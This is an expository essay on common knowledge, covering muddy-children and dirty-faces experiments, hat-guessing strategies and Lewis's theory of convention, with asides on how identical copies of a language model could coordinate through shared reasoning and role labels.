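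Copies of a model would presumably share such a limit, if they had one. Suppose, in the usual version where all the children answer at once, that every child has depth 2 and that this is common knowledge. If one, two or three children are muddy, they find out in round 1, 2 or 3 respectively, as usual. If four or more are muddy, they never find out, because each would need at least depth 3. If everyone says "no" in round 3, this still rules out exactly three muddy children, but only someone with greater depth than the children could use that information. From round 4 onwards, the children will say "no" in every remaining world, so their answers are not evidence of anything. In general, if the shared depth is *D*, the last round in which a unanimous "no" is informative is round *D* + 1.

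Knowing this limit can prevent a mistake. Imagine that a fifth child, Dora, can reason without limit, and that she is clean and sees four muddy children of depth 2. If she thinks that they are as deep as she is, she expects them to say "yes" in round 4. They don't, so she wrongly concludes that she is muddy too. If she knows their depth, she expects silence in round 4 whether she is muddy or not, and draws no conclusion. The same could happen among copies if an operator allowed one instance far more text for its reasoning than the others. The weights would be the same, but the instances would not get equally far, and each could learn about the others' allowance only from evidence. (A language model may also make errors at any depth, which a fixed limit does not capture.)

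### People whose partners are always right

A logical model can stipulate what an agent knows about its partners, but an experimenter has to give participants that knowledge. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, did this by giving each of 249 people, mostly students in Adelaide, three computers as partners in a version of the muddy children puzzle with red and white hats. The person saw the computers' hats but not their own, and an on-screen message constantly reminded them that there was at least one red hat. In each round, the person and the computers chose between "I have a red hat", "I have a white hat" and "I cannot possibly know". The instructions said that the computers could see everyone's hat but their own, and that they "ALWAYS choose the logically CORRECT answer".

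As in the original puzzle, a person who sees *m* red hats can work out their own colour in round *m* + 1, which takes *m* + 1 steps of reasoning.

| Steps needed | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.13% |
| 2 | 75.43% |
| 3 | 44.05% |
| 4 | 39.87% |

People failed more than half of the puzzles that needed three or four steps, although they knew that their computer partners never made a mistake. To learn anything from the computers' silence, people still had to work out for themselves what a correct reasoner would have said if their own hat had been the other colour.

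The small difference between three and four steps doesn't look like the result of people having different fixed limits on how many steps they can reason through, because such limits would be expected to stop some people at every level. People who did well on the three-step puzzles also tended to do well on the four-step ones (a correlation of 0.64), while success at two steps was less closely related to either (about 0.42). Bayer and Renou suggest that those who could solve three steps had understood the general principle. A person who understands the induction can count red hats and rounds, however many steps there are, without imagining what one computer thinks another computer thinks.

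Most mistakes came at the last step, when a person had to name a colour. In the two-step puzzles, 91% of first answers were correct, but the correct first answer was "I cannot possibly know", which a confused person could also give. A partner's "no" may likewise come from someone who is following the argument or someone who is lost, and their answers differ only in a later round.

The computers answered on the assumption that everyone, including the human, reasoned correctly. Bayer and Renou did not tell people this, partly because the explanation might have taught them how to solve the puzzle. In terms of the muddy children puzzle, they told people that their partners reasoned correctly, but not that each partner knew this about the others, which people need to know when there are three or more red hats.

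The researchers looked for signs that the omission mattered. When a person's own hat is white, the computers with red hats announce their colour first, and in the longer puzzles this shows that they relied on the others' earlier answers. When the person's hat is red, the person has to decide before the computers give any such sign. Doubts about the computers should therefore cause more errors with red hats. Among the 129 people who solved only one puzzle, the researchers found no significant difference in errors between red and white hats.

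### Human partners and reasons to speak

The earlier experiments used human partners. Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the "Dirty Faces" Game*, turned the muddy children puzzle into a game for two or three players. In each round, a player either waits or claims to have a dirty face. A correct claim earns money, a wrong one loses money, and any claim ends the game. With two players, someone who sees a dirty face should wait one round and, if the other player also waits, claim in the next. According to a summary in Lin's (2025) *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, about half of Weber's subjects failed to take this second step. The subjects were Caltech students, who are unusually good at logic puzzles.

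Bayer and Chan, in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, pointed out that under Weber's payoffs, a player who had worked out that their face was dirty did equally well by claiming at once or in the next round. With no reason to speak immediately, a rational player might keep quiet for a round despite knowing the answer, so the others could not safely treat silence as a sign of ignorance. The muddy children avoid this problem because they are truthful and have to answer every question.

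Bayer and Chan repeated Weber's three-player game and compared it with a version whose payoffs no longer allowed for such delays. The table shows how often players made the right choices, excluding cases where another player had ended the game too early. The last row gives the results with computer partners.

| Experiment | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Chan, Weber's payoffs | 86.7% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
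| Bayer and Chan, changed payoffs | 91.7% | 39.7% | 19.1% |
| Bayer and Renou, computer partners | 99.1% | 75.4% | 44.1% |

The changed payoffs nearly quadrupled the success rate at two steps, although the players were still people of unknown ability. Part of the increase may be unrelated to interpreting silence, since the new payoffs also gave each player a stronger reason to claim promptly. Success rose further with computer partners, which led Bayer and Renou to suggest that many failures in the earlier games came from players' doubts about others rather than their own limits. They warn, however, that the experiments are hard to compare.

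### How much doubt would justify waiting?

A player who is unsure of a partner's reasoning can still learn something from the partner's silence. Lin analyses the dirty-faces game with a model in which some players choose at random while the others reason to various depths, each believing that everyone else reasons less deeply. A simplified version shows how unsure a player can be of a partner's reasoning before the two-player argument fails.

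Suppose Ann sees that Bob's face is dirty, and that her own face is dirty with probability 2/3. Bob has just waited. Ann thinks that a proportion *q* of players wait or claim at random, with equal probability, and that all others claim at once if they see a clean face and wait if they see a dirty one. If Ann's face is dirty, Bob waits with probability 1 − *q*/2. If it is clean, he waits only if he is a random player who happens to choose waiting, which has probability *q*/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ann's face is dirty is now

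*P* = (4 − 2*q*) / (4 − *q*).

If Ann trusts Bob completely, *q* = 0 and *P* = 1. If she thinks one player in four is random, *P* is 14/15, or about 93%. If she thinks everyone is random, *P* is still 2/3 and she has learned nothing.

In Bayer and Chan's two-player game, a correct claim earned 100 units and a wrong one cost 400, so claiming in the second and last round had a positive expected payoff if *P* was above 4/5, which is true as long as *q* is below 2/3. The limit on *q* is lower if unreliable players always wait, as the doubtful Bill did in the muddy children puzzle, but even then Ann should claim if she thinks that more than half of all players are reliable.

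The actual players were much better than that. In the data Lin reports from this game, players who saw a clean face claimed in the first round 94% of the time, while those who saw a dirty face waited 79% of the time. So a player who saw a dirty face and whose partner then waited had about a 97% chance of having a dirty face too. Yet only 62% of players in this situation claimed. The rest must have failed to follow the argument, greatly underestimated their partners or been very reluctant to risk a loss.

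The random players in this model also differ from the doubtful Bill when a game has more rounds. A random player will probably claim eventually, so each further silence makes it more likely that the partner is reasoning. With *q* at one in four, a second silence raises *P* from 93% to 96%. If a partner always waits, Ann learns nothing from further silences.

### Seeing a silence and imagining it

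Lin also tested whether it matters that a player actually observes the silence. In the experiment, 118 students at the University of California, Irvine, played a two-player dirty-faces game of up to five rounds. Sixty played round by round. The other 58 saw their partner's face and then chose a complete plan, such as "claim in round 2 if nobody has claimed before", which a computer carried out for them. The two versions are equivalent in standard game theory, and the partners came from the same group of students.

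When the partner's face was clean, over 80% claimed in round 1 in both versions. When it was dirty, 60.0% of those who played round by round claimed after one silent round. Among the planners who had not chosen to claim in round 1, only 22.3% planned to claim in round 2, and the most common plan was to wait for the whole game.

Lin's model accounts for some of this difference. A random player who plays round by round claims in the first round half the time, but one who picks at random from six plans does so one time in six. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that a planner has seen a dirty face. But with the proportions of player types estimated from earlier data, the model predicted a gap that ranged from −19 to +31 percentage points depending on the payoffs. The observed gap was between 30 and 43 points for every set of payoffs, so doubt about random partners, as the model represents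 it, cannot explain the whole gap.

Another likely reason is that planners had to suppose their partner would be silent and reason from that, while the other players actually observed the silence. Instance A in the coin example must also reason from a supposed observation when it works out what B would conclude from heads. An ideal reasoner reaches the same result from a supposed observation as from a real one, but these students did not.

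### Why the experiments disagree about beliefs

In *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Grehl and Tutić (2015) tested whether people fail in the dirty-faces game because they cannot reason far enough or because they don't trust the other players to do so. They found that beliefs about the other players' rationality were "completely irrelevant" to the failures. Their estimates of people's reasoning ability were also lower than earlier estimates. People who were good at reasoning backwards from the end of a game tended to do better in the dirty-faces game.

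*Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2024) reports a different result from two other games. In the guessing game, two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer their number is to a fixed fraction of the other's. If both reason without limit, both choose 1. In the ring game, each of four players chooses one of three actions, and a player's payoff depends on their own action and that of the next player in the ring. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever the others do. The third player can therefore predict the fourth's choice, the second can predict the third's, and the first can predict the second's.

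The 293 people in the analysis played both games against two kinds of opponent. In one condition, the opponents were computers programmed to earn as much as possible, on the assumption that everyone else was trying to do the same and that everyone believed this of the computers. In the other, the opponents' moves were choices other people had made earlier. Against the computers, the proportion who chose 1 in the guessing games was 13 to 16 percentage points higher. In the ring games, the proportion of fully rational choices was 10 to 15 points higher in the three positions that required predicting someone else.

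Chen and colleagues also classified people by how many steps they reasoned, using each person's weaker result from the two games. Against computers, which were known to be rational, 52 of the 293 people reached the highest level, four steps, compared with 20 against human choices. But most people did no better against computers, and 227 did not get beyond two steps even then.

| Experiment | Game | Partners | Result |
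|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Dirty faces | People | About half fail at two steps |
| Bayer and Chan | Dirty faces, two sets of payoffs | People | More success when delay no longer makes sense |
| Bayer and Renou | Red hats | Computers known to be correct | More success than in earlier games with people |
| Grehl and Tutić | Dirty faces | Rational computers | Beliefs about partners do not explain the failures |
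| Chen and colleagues | Ring and guessing games | Rational computers or earlier human choices | More steps against computers |
| Lin | Dirty faces, round by round or planned | People | More success when players observe the silence |

One difference between the games is how much doubt about the partner should change a player's choice. In a guessing game where the fraction is one half, a player who expects the other to choose 20 should choose 10. Choosing 1 would be a mistake, however well the player can reason, because the best choice depends directly on what the partner is expected to do. In the two-player dirty-faces game, the best choice stays the same until the doubt becomes severe, as the calculation for Ann shows. The findings that beliefs matter a great deal in the guessing game and very little in the dirty-faces game could therefore both be right. This explanation is weaker with more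 dirty faces, because a player then has to rely on several partners and on their trust in one another.

This does not settle the conflict with Bayer and Renou, whose red-hat puzzle has the same logic as the dirty-faces game. But they had no group with human partners, so they argued that beliefs matter by comparing their results with other experiments, which differed in several respects. In the dirty-faces game, waiting is the safe choice because it costs nothing directly, while a wrong claim can cost four times what a correct one earns. In the red-hat puzzle, a wrong "I cannot possibly know" cost as much as a wrong colour. Bayer and Renou also told participants that each question had a correct answer, and many participants solved seven or fourteen puzzles in a row. They improved with practice, even without being told whether they had been right. Any of these features could have raised the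 success rate without changing what people believed about their partners.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this weakness because the same people faced both kinds of opponent. But the researchers acknowledge that describing how a rational computer thinks may teach people to think that way themselves. They propose adding a group that reads the description of the computers but plays against people. If this group also did better, the description would have improved people's own reasoning, and greater trust in their partners could not fully explain the gain.

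The evidence so far suggests that players in the dirty-faces game are held back mainly by the limits of their own reasoning, and that doubt about partners matters mostly to those who can already complete the argument. The guessing games fit this reading. When Chen and colleagues left out everyone who had chosen 1, guesses against computers no longer differed significantly from guesses against people.

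## Hat games that a shared rule can win without an announcement

The muddy children learn nothing until their father announces that somebody is muddy. In some hat games, players who hear no announcement about the hats still do much better than independent guessers because they agree on a rule beforehand. They meet before anyone has a hat, so the meeting gives them a shared way of reasoning but no evidence about the colours.

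### Three players who may pass

The computer scientist Todd Ebert posed the best-known of these games in his 1998 PhD thesis. Alice, Bob and Charlie each receive a red or blue hat, depending on a separate coin toss, and each sees only the other two hats. At the same time, each player either guesses the colour of their own hat or passes. They win as a team if at least one player guesses right and nobody guesses wrong. If Alice always says "red" and the others always pass, they win half the time.

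Ebert's solution is that a player who sees two hats of the same colour names the other colour, and a player who sees two different colours passes. Paterson and Stinson (2010), in *Yet Another Hat Game*, check the rule against all eight colourings, which are equally likely:

| Hats of Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, red | "blue" | "blue" | "blue" | lose |
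| red, red, blue | pass | pass | "blue" | win |
| red, blue, red | pass | "blue" | pass | win |
| blue, red, red | "blue" | pass | pass | win |
| blue, blue, red | pass | pass | "red" | win |
| blue, red, blue | pass | "red" | pass | win |
| red, blue, blue | "red" | pass | pass | win |
| blue, blue, blue | "red" | "red" | "red" | lose |

The team wins in six of the eight colourings, or 75% of the time, although each guess is right only half the time. Alice, Bob and Charlie each guess in four colourings and are right in two. Of the twelve guesses in the table, the six right ones fall in six different colourings, and the six wrong ones all fall in the other two.

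When Alice sees two red hats, her own is equally likely to be red or blue. She says "blue" because the rule requires it, so even when her hat is blue, she doesn't know it. No player learns their own hat's color from the rule before answering. The rule works by making wrong guesses occur together in the same rounds while spreading correct guesses across different rounds.

No rule can do better with three players. If Alice guesses correctly in some colouring, she makes the same guess when only her own hat changes colour, because she sees the same two hats. Her guess is then wrong and the team loses. Every winning colouring therefore differs by one hat from a losing one. Each losing colouring differs by one hat from only three others, so a rule can win at most three colourings for each one it loses.

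The players depend on each other to follow the rule. If Charlie always passes while Alice and Bob keep to it, the team no longer wins when Charlie has the odd hat, and its success rate falls back to 50%. The players use their knowledge of the rule to work things out only after everyone has answered. If Charlie says "blue" and the others pass, Alice can infer that he saw two red hats, so hers is red. All three players then know the color of every hat, but too late to affect the result.

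### A line of four prisoners

Players who answer in turn and hear each other can use a shared rule to gain knowledge as the game goes on. Four prisoners, Pia, Quentin, Rosa and Sam, stand in a line facing the same way, with Pia at the back and Sam at the front. Each wears a red or blue hat and sees only the hats in front. Starting with Pia, each must guess the color of their own hat by saying "red" or "blue", and they want as many correct guesses as possible.

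Nobody can see Pia's hat except the people who put it there, so she has an even chance of being right whatever she says. She can use her one word to help the others instead. Suppose they have agreed on the "odd rule", under which Pia says "red" if she sees an odd number of red hats and "blue" if she sees an even number. If only Rosa's hat is blue, the game goes as follows:

| Prisoner | Sees ahead | Has heard | Works out | Says |
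|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | red, blue, red | nothing | two red hats ahead, an even number | "blue" |
| Quentin | blue, red | "blue" | one red hat ahead, so his must be red to make the number even | "red" |
| Rosa | red | "blue", "red" | Quentin's and Sam's are red, so hers must be blue | "blue" |
| Sam | nothing | "blue", "red", "blue" | only Quentin's is red so far, so his must be red | "red" |

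Pia is wrong about her own hat, but the other three are certain of theirs. Sam sees no hats, so at first he considers eight patterns possible for Quentin, Rosa and himself. Pia's answer leaves the four patterns with an even number of red hats, Quentin's answer leaves two, and Rosa's leaves one.

*When Strategies Do Not Determine Play* (Hegedűs and Kovács, 2026) proves that no strategy can guarantee four correct answers. If everyone were always right, changing only one prisoner's hat would change nothing that this prisoner sees or hears, so the prisoner would give the same answer, which would now be wrong.

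Without the agreement, Quentin would learn nothing from Pia's "blue", because she might be guessing. The players need evidence as well as the agreement. If Rosa couldn't see Sam's hat, she would know that exactly one of she and Sam had a red hat, but not which one. She also couldn't work out her own hat's color if she could see Sam's hat but had missed Quentin's answer.

The prisoners could just as well have agreed on an "even rule", under which Pia says "red" if she sees an even number of red hats. Suppose she follows the even rule while the other three all think she is following the odd one. She says "red". Quentin takes this to mean an odd number, sees one red hat ahead and wrongly concludes that his own is blue. Rosa misreads Pia the same way, but she also believes Quentin's wrong answer, and the two errors cancel. She correctly says "blue", and Sam correctly says "red".

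Apart from Pia, each prisoner is right exactly when they use the same rule as the person directly behind them. Rosa, for example, heard Pia's word and can see Sam's hat, so she knows everything that went into Quentin's answer except the colour of her own hat. If she also knows which rule Quentin used, she can work out her colour from that answer, whatever Pia meant. If each prisoner privately tossed a coin to choose between the odd and even rules, each would therefore be right only half the time, no better than guessing.

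Rosa also needs less knowledge about other people's knowledge than a muddy child does. Under the plan, the hats Quentin sees and the words he hears determine what he says, so Rosa only has to know that he will follow it. She needs further levels of knowledge if the prisoners are free to abandon the plan, because Quentin then has a reason to follow it only if he expects that Pia did.

### Two players, at least one of whom must be right

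In the smallest hat game, two players, Uma and Vik, see each other's hats and must both guess the colour of their own at the same time. They win if at least one is right. Independent guesses would succeed 75% of the time, but the players always win if Uma guesses the colour she sees and Vik guesses the opposite of the colour he sees.

| Uma's hat | Vik's hat | Uma says | Vik says | Who is right |
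|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | "red" | "blue" | Uma |
| red | blue | "blue" | "blue" | Vik |
| blue | red | "red" | "red" | Vik |
| blue | blue | "blue" | "red" | Uma |

Uma guesses as if the hats match, and Vik guesses as if they differ. The hats must either match or differ, so it is common knowledge that exactly one player will be right, although neither knows which.

Hardin and Taylor, in *An Introduction to Infinite Hat Problems*, show that no strategy can change the average number of correct guesses. With two players and two colours, the average is always one, because whatever a player sees, their guess is right for one colour of their own hat and wrong for the other. Uma and Vik's strategy produces exactly one correct guess in every colouring. Ebert's players, who may pass, do best by concentrating their wrong guesses in as few colourings as possible.

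Uma and Vik cannot guarantee success if they both follow the same deterministic rule and have nothing to tell them apart. If both hats are the same colour, the players see the same thing and give the same answer, so they must say "red" when both hats are red and "blue" when both are blue. The rule must therefore be to name the colour one sees, but then both players are wrong whenever the hats differ. *Slavic Techniques for Hat Guessing Algorithms* (McInnis, 2025) counts sixteen possible pairs of rules for the two players and finds only one solution, apart from swapping the roles.

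The same argument applies to two copies of a language model. In the earlier notation, each copy's output is *f*(*c*, *ε*). If both hats are red and the contexts *c* are otherwise identical, the shared function *f* gives both copies the same answer, apart from the random noise *ε*. This is true however well each copy knows *f*. Noise can make the answers differ but cannot guarantee that they differ in the right way. If each copy tossed its own coin to decide whether to assume matching or different hats, they would again win 75% of the time.

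### Role labels as evidence

The operator can solve the problem by telling Uma that she is player 1 and Vik that he is player 2. Both can then follow the rule "player 1 names the colour seen, and player 2 names the opposite". Uma and Vik still share a procedure, but their evidence now differs. The label has to come from outside, like the result of a coin toss, because a copy can't work out from a shared *f* which player it is.

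Labels that the operator assigns in private may not be enough to guarantee a win. If both players are told that they are player 1, both name the colour they see and lose whenever the hats differ. Even correct labels can fail if the players are unsure about each other's. Suppose both know that a player without a label would name the opposite of the colour seen. Vik has been told that he is player 2 but thinks that Uma has no label. He expects her to name the opposite colour, so he names the one he sees. If Uma has been told that she is player 1 and acts on it, she also names the colour she sees, and they again lose whenever the hats differ.

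The players can lose in the same way even if each knows about the other's label. Suppose Vik wrongly believes that Uma thinks he doesn't know about her label. He then reasons that she expects him to assume she has no label and name the colour he sees, so she will name the opposite colour. He therefore names the colour he sees, and if Uma simply acts on her label, they lose. Similar doubts can arise at higher levels. The labels would still work if both players obeyed them without thinking about each other, but players who reason about each other need the labels to be common knowledge. The operator can make them common knowledge by reading out both labels while both players listen.

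Larger groups may need more labels. McInnis describes a game with seven players and seven colours in which each player sees every hat but their own, and at least one must again guess correctly. The players number the colours from 0 to 6 and do the same for themselves, so that each player has a different number. Each player then assumes that the sum of the seven hat numbers leaves a remainder equal to their own number when divided by seven, and names the colour that would make this true. Exactly one of them is right. If two players had the same number, nobody would assume one of the remainders, and everybody would be wrong in the seventh of all colourings that leave it.

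Hardin and Taylor consider players in a ring, each of whom can see the next player's hat, with two possible hat colours. In their strategy, one designated player names the colour of the next hat and all the others name the opposite colour. If all the others are wrong, every hat has the same colour, so the designated player is right. With exactly three players, no one has to be designated. If all three name the colour of the next hat, they can all be wrong only if each hat differs from the next, which is impossible with two colours and three hats. They still need to agree on which neighbour counts as "next".

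The prisoners in the line don't need separate labels either, because they can all follow the instruction "if nobody has spoken, report the parity; otherwise, work out your own colour". Pia infers from the silence that she is first. The silence is also evidence, and relying on it would fail if Quentin couldn't hear Pia and thought he was the first speaker.

An extreme case of missing labels is a prediction game with infinitely many players, one for each moment in time. Each player sees the entire past and guesses the present state of some system. Hardin and Taylor found a strategy by which all but countably many players are right, a negligible number of errors compared with the number of moments. A version of it also works for players who don't know what time it is. Bajpai and Velleman (2015), in *Anonymity in Predicting the Future*, show that players can do equally well without knowing how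 fast time passes. But if they also can't detect any smooth stretching or squeezing of time, then in some history the past looks the same to all of them, so they all make the same guess and only countably many are right.

### Whether copies could skip the strategy meeting

The players agree on a common rule at the meeting, but copies of a model might be able to reach one without meeting. If each copy works out the best rule, taking into account that the others are copies doing the same, they might all arrive at the same answer. How well this works depends on how many equally good rules there are and whether anything singles one out.

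| Game | Best deterministic rules | What could single one out |
|---|---|---|
| Ebert's game | 4 | Only one treats all players alike |
| Line of four | 2, the odd rule and the even rule | Nothing in the game itself |
| Two-player game | 2, which differ in who takes which role | Commonly known labels, together with a rule for using them |

In Ebert's game, the players choose two colourings of the hats on which they will lose. A player who sees hats that match one of these colourings guesses that their own hat is the colour that doesn't match. The two losing colourings must differ in all three hats, so there are four possible pairs. One pair is "all red" and "all blue". Each of the other three pairs treats one player differently from the other two, such as "only Charlie blue" and "only Charlie red". Copies that look for the best rule that gives no player a special role will therefore all find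 Ebert's rule, which loses on "all red" and "all blue".

This is peculiar to small groups. For seven players, the best strategy loses on 16 of the 128 colourings, chosen so that each of the other 112 differs by one hat from exactly one of the 16. In those 112, one player guesses correctly and the rest pass, so the team wins 87.5% of the time. The choice comes from a Hamming code, a method for correcting errors in transmitted data, and it requires the players to know their numbers. In *On Hats and other Covers*, Lenstra and Seroussi also examined players who are indistinguishable and must all use the same rule, based only on how many hats of each colour they see. Such a rule can be optimal for at most three players. As the group grows, the best success rate with a shared rule approaches two thirds, while players with separate roles can come as close to certainty as they like.

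In the line, Pia's word has to change whenever any one of the three hats ahead of her changes colour, since otherwise the prisoner wearing that hat could not always work out its colour. Only the odd and even rules do this, and they work equally well. Hegedűs and Kovács use the even rule, in which the rear prisoner says "red" for an even number of red hats. Paterson and Stinson, whose hats are grey and brown, use the odd rule, in which "brown" means an odd number of brown hats. If Pia had learned the puzzle from one paper and Quentin from the other, he would be wrong every time.

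Copies of the model would have been trained on the same papers and would share any preference for the odd or the even rule. But Pia chooses a rule in a context that describes three hats, and Quentin has to predict her choice from a context that describes two hats and a spoken word. They succeed only if their shared procedure picks the same rule in both contexts. Whether real copies do this would have to be tested by experiment.

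Knowing the procedure perfectly would not help Quentin if Pia's choice of rule depended on something he cannot see. Suppose the model, when at the back of the line, follows the odd rule if the hat in front of it is blue and the even rule if that hat is red. Changing Quentin's hat from blue to red switches the number of red hats between odd and even, but it also switches Pia's rule, so she says the same word and Quentin learns nothing about his hat.

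*Winkler's Hat Guessing Game* (Doerr, 2013) describes a similar problem with a rule that players had agreed on openly. The mathematician Peter Winkler suggested the game, in which any number of players see all hats but their own and guess at once, aiming for as many correct guesses as possible. If the players form pairs and each pair plays like Uma and Vik, exactly half are right. If they all name the colour they see more of, everyone with the more common colour is right when one colour clearly dominates, but everyone is wrong when the colours are evenly split. An obvious compromise is to follow the majority when the colours look unbalanced and to play in pairs otherwise.

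The compromise can fail because a player's own hat affects how unbalanced the colours look. For example, ten players, six with red hats and four with blue, might agree to say the majority colour if they see at least six hats of one colour, and to play in pairs otherwise. The players with blue hats see six red ones and wrongly say "red". Those with red hats see only five, so they play in pairs, even if their partners are following the majority. In the worst case only one of the ten is right, although pairing alone would have guaranteed five. All ten know the rule and apply it correctly, but they see different hats and so follow different parts of it.

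Doerr's solution divides the players into groups, keeping partners together. Each group bases its thresholds for following the majority on the hats outside the group, which all its members can see, so they all use the same thresholds. The members of at most one group can then follow different parts of the rule in this harmful way.

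## Lewis's two conditions: a public basis and shared standards of inference

Doerr's players keep their rule consistent by basing it on hats that everyone in a group can see. This works only if each member can count on the others to see those hats and draw the same conclusion. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis built his account of common knowledge on these two requirements. He wanted to explain how people coordinate without a new agreement for each occasion, as drivers do when they keep to the right, so he had to explain where their expectations of each other come from.

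### Two people who agree to meet again

In one of Lewis's examples, two people have been talking and want to continue the next day. Call them Nora and Omar. As they part, Nora tells Omar that she will return tomorrow. Let *M* be the state of affairs that Nora said this to Omar face to face, and let *x* be the claim that she will return.

For Lewis, a state of affairs "indicates" a claim to someone if having reason to believe that the state of affairs holds would thereby give that person reason to believe the claim. *M* is a basis for common knowledge of *x* if it holds and meets three conditions:

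1. Both people have reason to believe that *M* holds.
2. *M* indicates to both that both have reason to believe that *M* holds.
3. *M* indicates to both that *x* is true.

*M* meets these conditions because Nora and Omar both heard her words, each could see that the other was there, and people who say such things usually come back. The father's statement to the muddy children is also a basis.

Lewis added that the argument also needs premises about people's rationality, inductive standards and background information. Inductive standards are the rules by which someone goes beyond what the evidence strictly proves, for example from Nora's words to her return. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden turned this remark into a fourth condition in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003):

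4. If *M* indicates something to one person, that person has reason to believe that *M* indicates it to the other as well.

Vromen (2023) points out in *Reasoning with reasons* that the fourth condition has to hold only for *x* and for claims about who has reason to believe *x*. Nora and Omar therefore don't have to reason alike about everything.

### Deriving the first three levels

The derivation also uses two rules. By the detachment rule, if *M* indicates a claim to Omar and he has reason to believe *M*, then he has reason to believe the claim. By the transfer rule, if *M* indicates to Omar that Nora has reason to believe *M*, and Omar has reason to believe that *M* indicates some claim to Nora, then *M* indicates to Omar that Nora has reason to believe that claim.

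The table follows the version of Cubitt and Sugden's proof in Vanderschraaf and Sillari's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* (2022), adapted to two people.

| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both have reason to believe *M* | Condition 1 |
| 2 | *M* indicates to both that both have reason to believe *M* | Condition 2 |
| 3 | *M* indicates *x* to both | Condition 3 |
| 4 | Both have reason to believe *x* (first level) | Lines 1 and 3, detachment |
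| 5 | Both have reason to believe that *M* indicates *x* to both | Line 3, **condition 4** |
| 6 | *M* indicates to both that both have reason to believe *x* | Lines 2 and 5, transfer |
| 7 | Both have reason to believe that both have reason to believe *x* (second level) | Lines 1 and 6, detachment |
| 8 | Both have reason to believe that *M* indicates to both that both have reason to believe *x* | Line 6, **condition 4** |
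| 9 | *M* indicates to both that both have reason to believe that both have reason to believe *x* | Lines 2 and 8, transfer |
| 10 | Both have reason to believe that both have reason to believe that both have reason to believe *x* (third level) | Lines 1 and 9, detachment |

Each further level takes three more lines and uses the fourth condition once more. The first level doesn't need it, because Omar doesn't have to know how Nora reasons to expect her to return.

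Lewis called this endless series "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", and he expected people to form actual beliefs only at the first few levels. The series also doesn't guarantee that *x* is true, because Nora may break her word, so Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate. Vromen writes that Cubitt and Sugden showed that actual common belief would follow under much stronger assumptions, mainly that everyone reasons faultlessly and that *M* is also a basis for common knowledge that they do.

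Aumann's partitions describe what each agent knows in each state, but not how the agents came to know it. *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014) treats this as the main difference between Aumann's approach and Lewis's. Lewis's account sets out the steps in the agents' reasoning, so it shows which steps require knowledge of the other person's reasoning and which require knowledge of their evidence.

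### A gap in Lewis's argument

Lewis inferred line 6 directly from lines 2 and 3, on the grounds that Nora and Omar have reason to believe they share standards and background information. Vromen found that this step does not follow from Lewis's definition of indication or his remarks about shared standards, so it has to be an additional assumption.

Cubitt and Sugden had divided the step into the fourth condition and the transfer rule. They took "Omar has reason to believe *x*" to mean that *x* follows in the logic of reasoning that Omar accepts. Vromen objects that such a logic has to be consistent, so nobody could have reasons for two contradictory claims, yet people often do. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which was a reason to think he wasn't. On Cubitt and Sugden's reading, people also have reason to believe every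 logical truth, which Vromen doubts Lewis intended.

Vromen's repair treats reasons as objects that people can combine. If *s* is a reason for Omar to believe that *M* implies *x*, and *t* is a reason for him to believe *M*, then *s* and *t* together form a reason for him to believe *x*. "*M* indicates *x* to Omar" now means that Omar has a reason to believe that *M* implies *x*. Both the detachment rule and the transfer rule then become theorems. For Omar, the argument from line 2 to line 6 runs as follows:

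- By the fourth condition, Omar has a reason to believe that Nora has a reason to believe that *M* implies *x*.
- He therefore has a reason to believe that if Nora has a reason to believe *M*, she has a reason to believe *x*.
- By line 2, he has a reason to believe that *M* implies that Nora has a reason to believe *M*.
- Combining these, he has a reason to believe that *M* implies that Nora has a reason to believe *x*, which is line 6.

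Vromen extends the proof to all levels by induction, without assuming that people have reason to believe every logical truth. The fourth condition remains an assumption, because logic alone cannot establish that Nora and Omar have reason to believe that they interpret her words alike.

### Removing the shared standards or the basis

Suppose Omar comes from abroad and, for all Nora knows, people there say "I'll be back tomorrow" as a polite way of leaving for good. In fact, Omar takes her words literally. The first three conditions hold, so lines 1 to 4 hold too, and both have reason to believe that she will return. But line 5 fails because Nora has no reason to believe that her words indicate to Omar that she will return. She knows what he heard but not how he interpreted it, and she may decide not to come because she doubts that he will be there.

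The derivation can also fail at a later step. Nora and Omar may each have reason to believe that the other takes the promise at face value, but no reason to believe that the other draws conclusions about what people expect of one another. The fourth condition then holds for *x* but not for claims about reasons to believe *x*. Lines 5 to 7 still follow, but line 8 does not, so the chain stops at the second level.

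Now suppose that Nora and Omar share their standards and have reason to believe that they do, but instead of telling Omar her plans, Nora slips a card into his coat pocket that reads "I'll be back tomorrow". He finds it that evening. Let *M* be the state of affairs that she put the card there. Both have reason to believe *M*, and *M* indicates to both that she will return. Line 2 fails because *M* does not indicate to Nora that Omar has reason to believe *M*, since he may not have looked in his pocket. Line 5 still holds because Nora knows what Omar would conclude from the card, but line 6 also needs line 2, so there is again no second level.

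Choosing a different *M* doesn't help. "Omar has read the card" would indicate to both that he expects her, but Nora has no reason to believe he has read it, so this *M* fails the first condition.

In both stories the chain ends after line 4, but Nora would have to ask Omar a different question in each to restore it. In the first she would have to ask how he understands the phrase, and in the second whether he has found the card. Two instances of a model are in the same position as Nora in the second story if they know they are copies but don't know what the other has read.

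### What sharing a model contributes to the fourth condition

The fourth condition, as stated above, lets each person infer that whatever *M* indicates to them, it also indicates to the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's slightly different version, if *M* indicates something to Omar, Nora has reason to believe that it does. The derivation works with either version, because line 3 applies to both people.

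In the encyclopedia's version, Nora needs to know how Omar reasons from *M*, but the two don't have to reason alike in general. If she knew his country's customs well, she could predict how he would understand her words even if she would have understood them differently. Similarity is another way to get this knowledge, and copies of a model can use it once they know they are copies.

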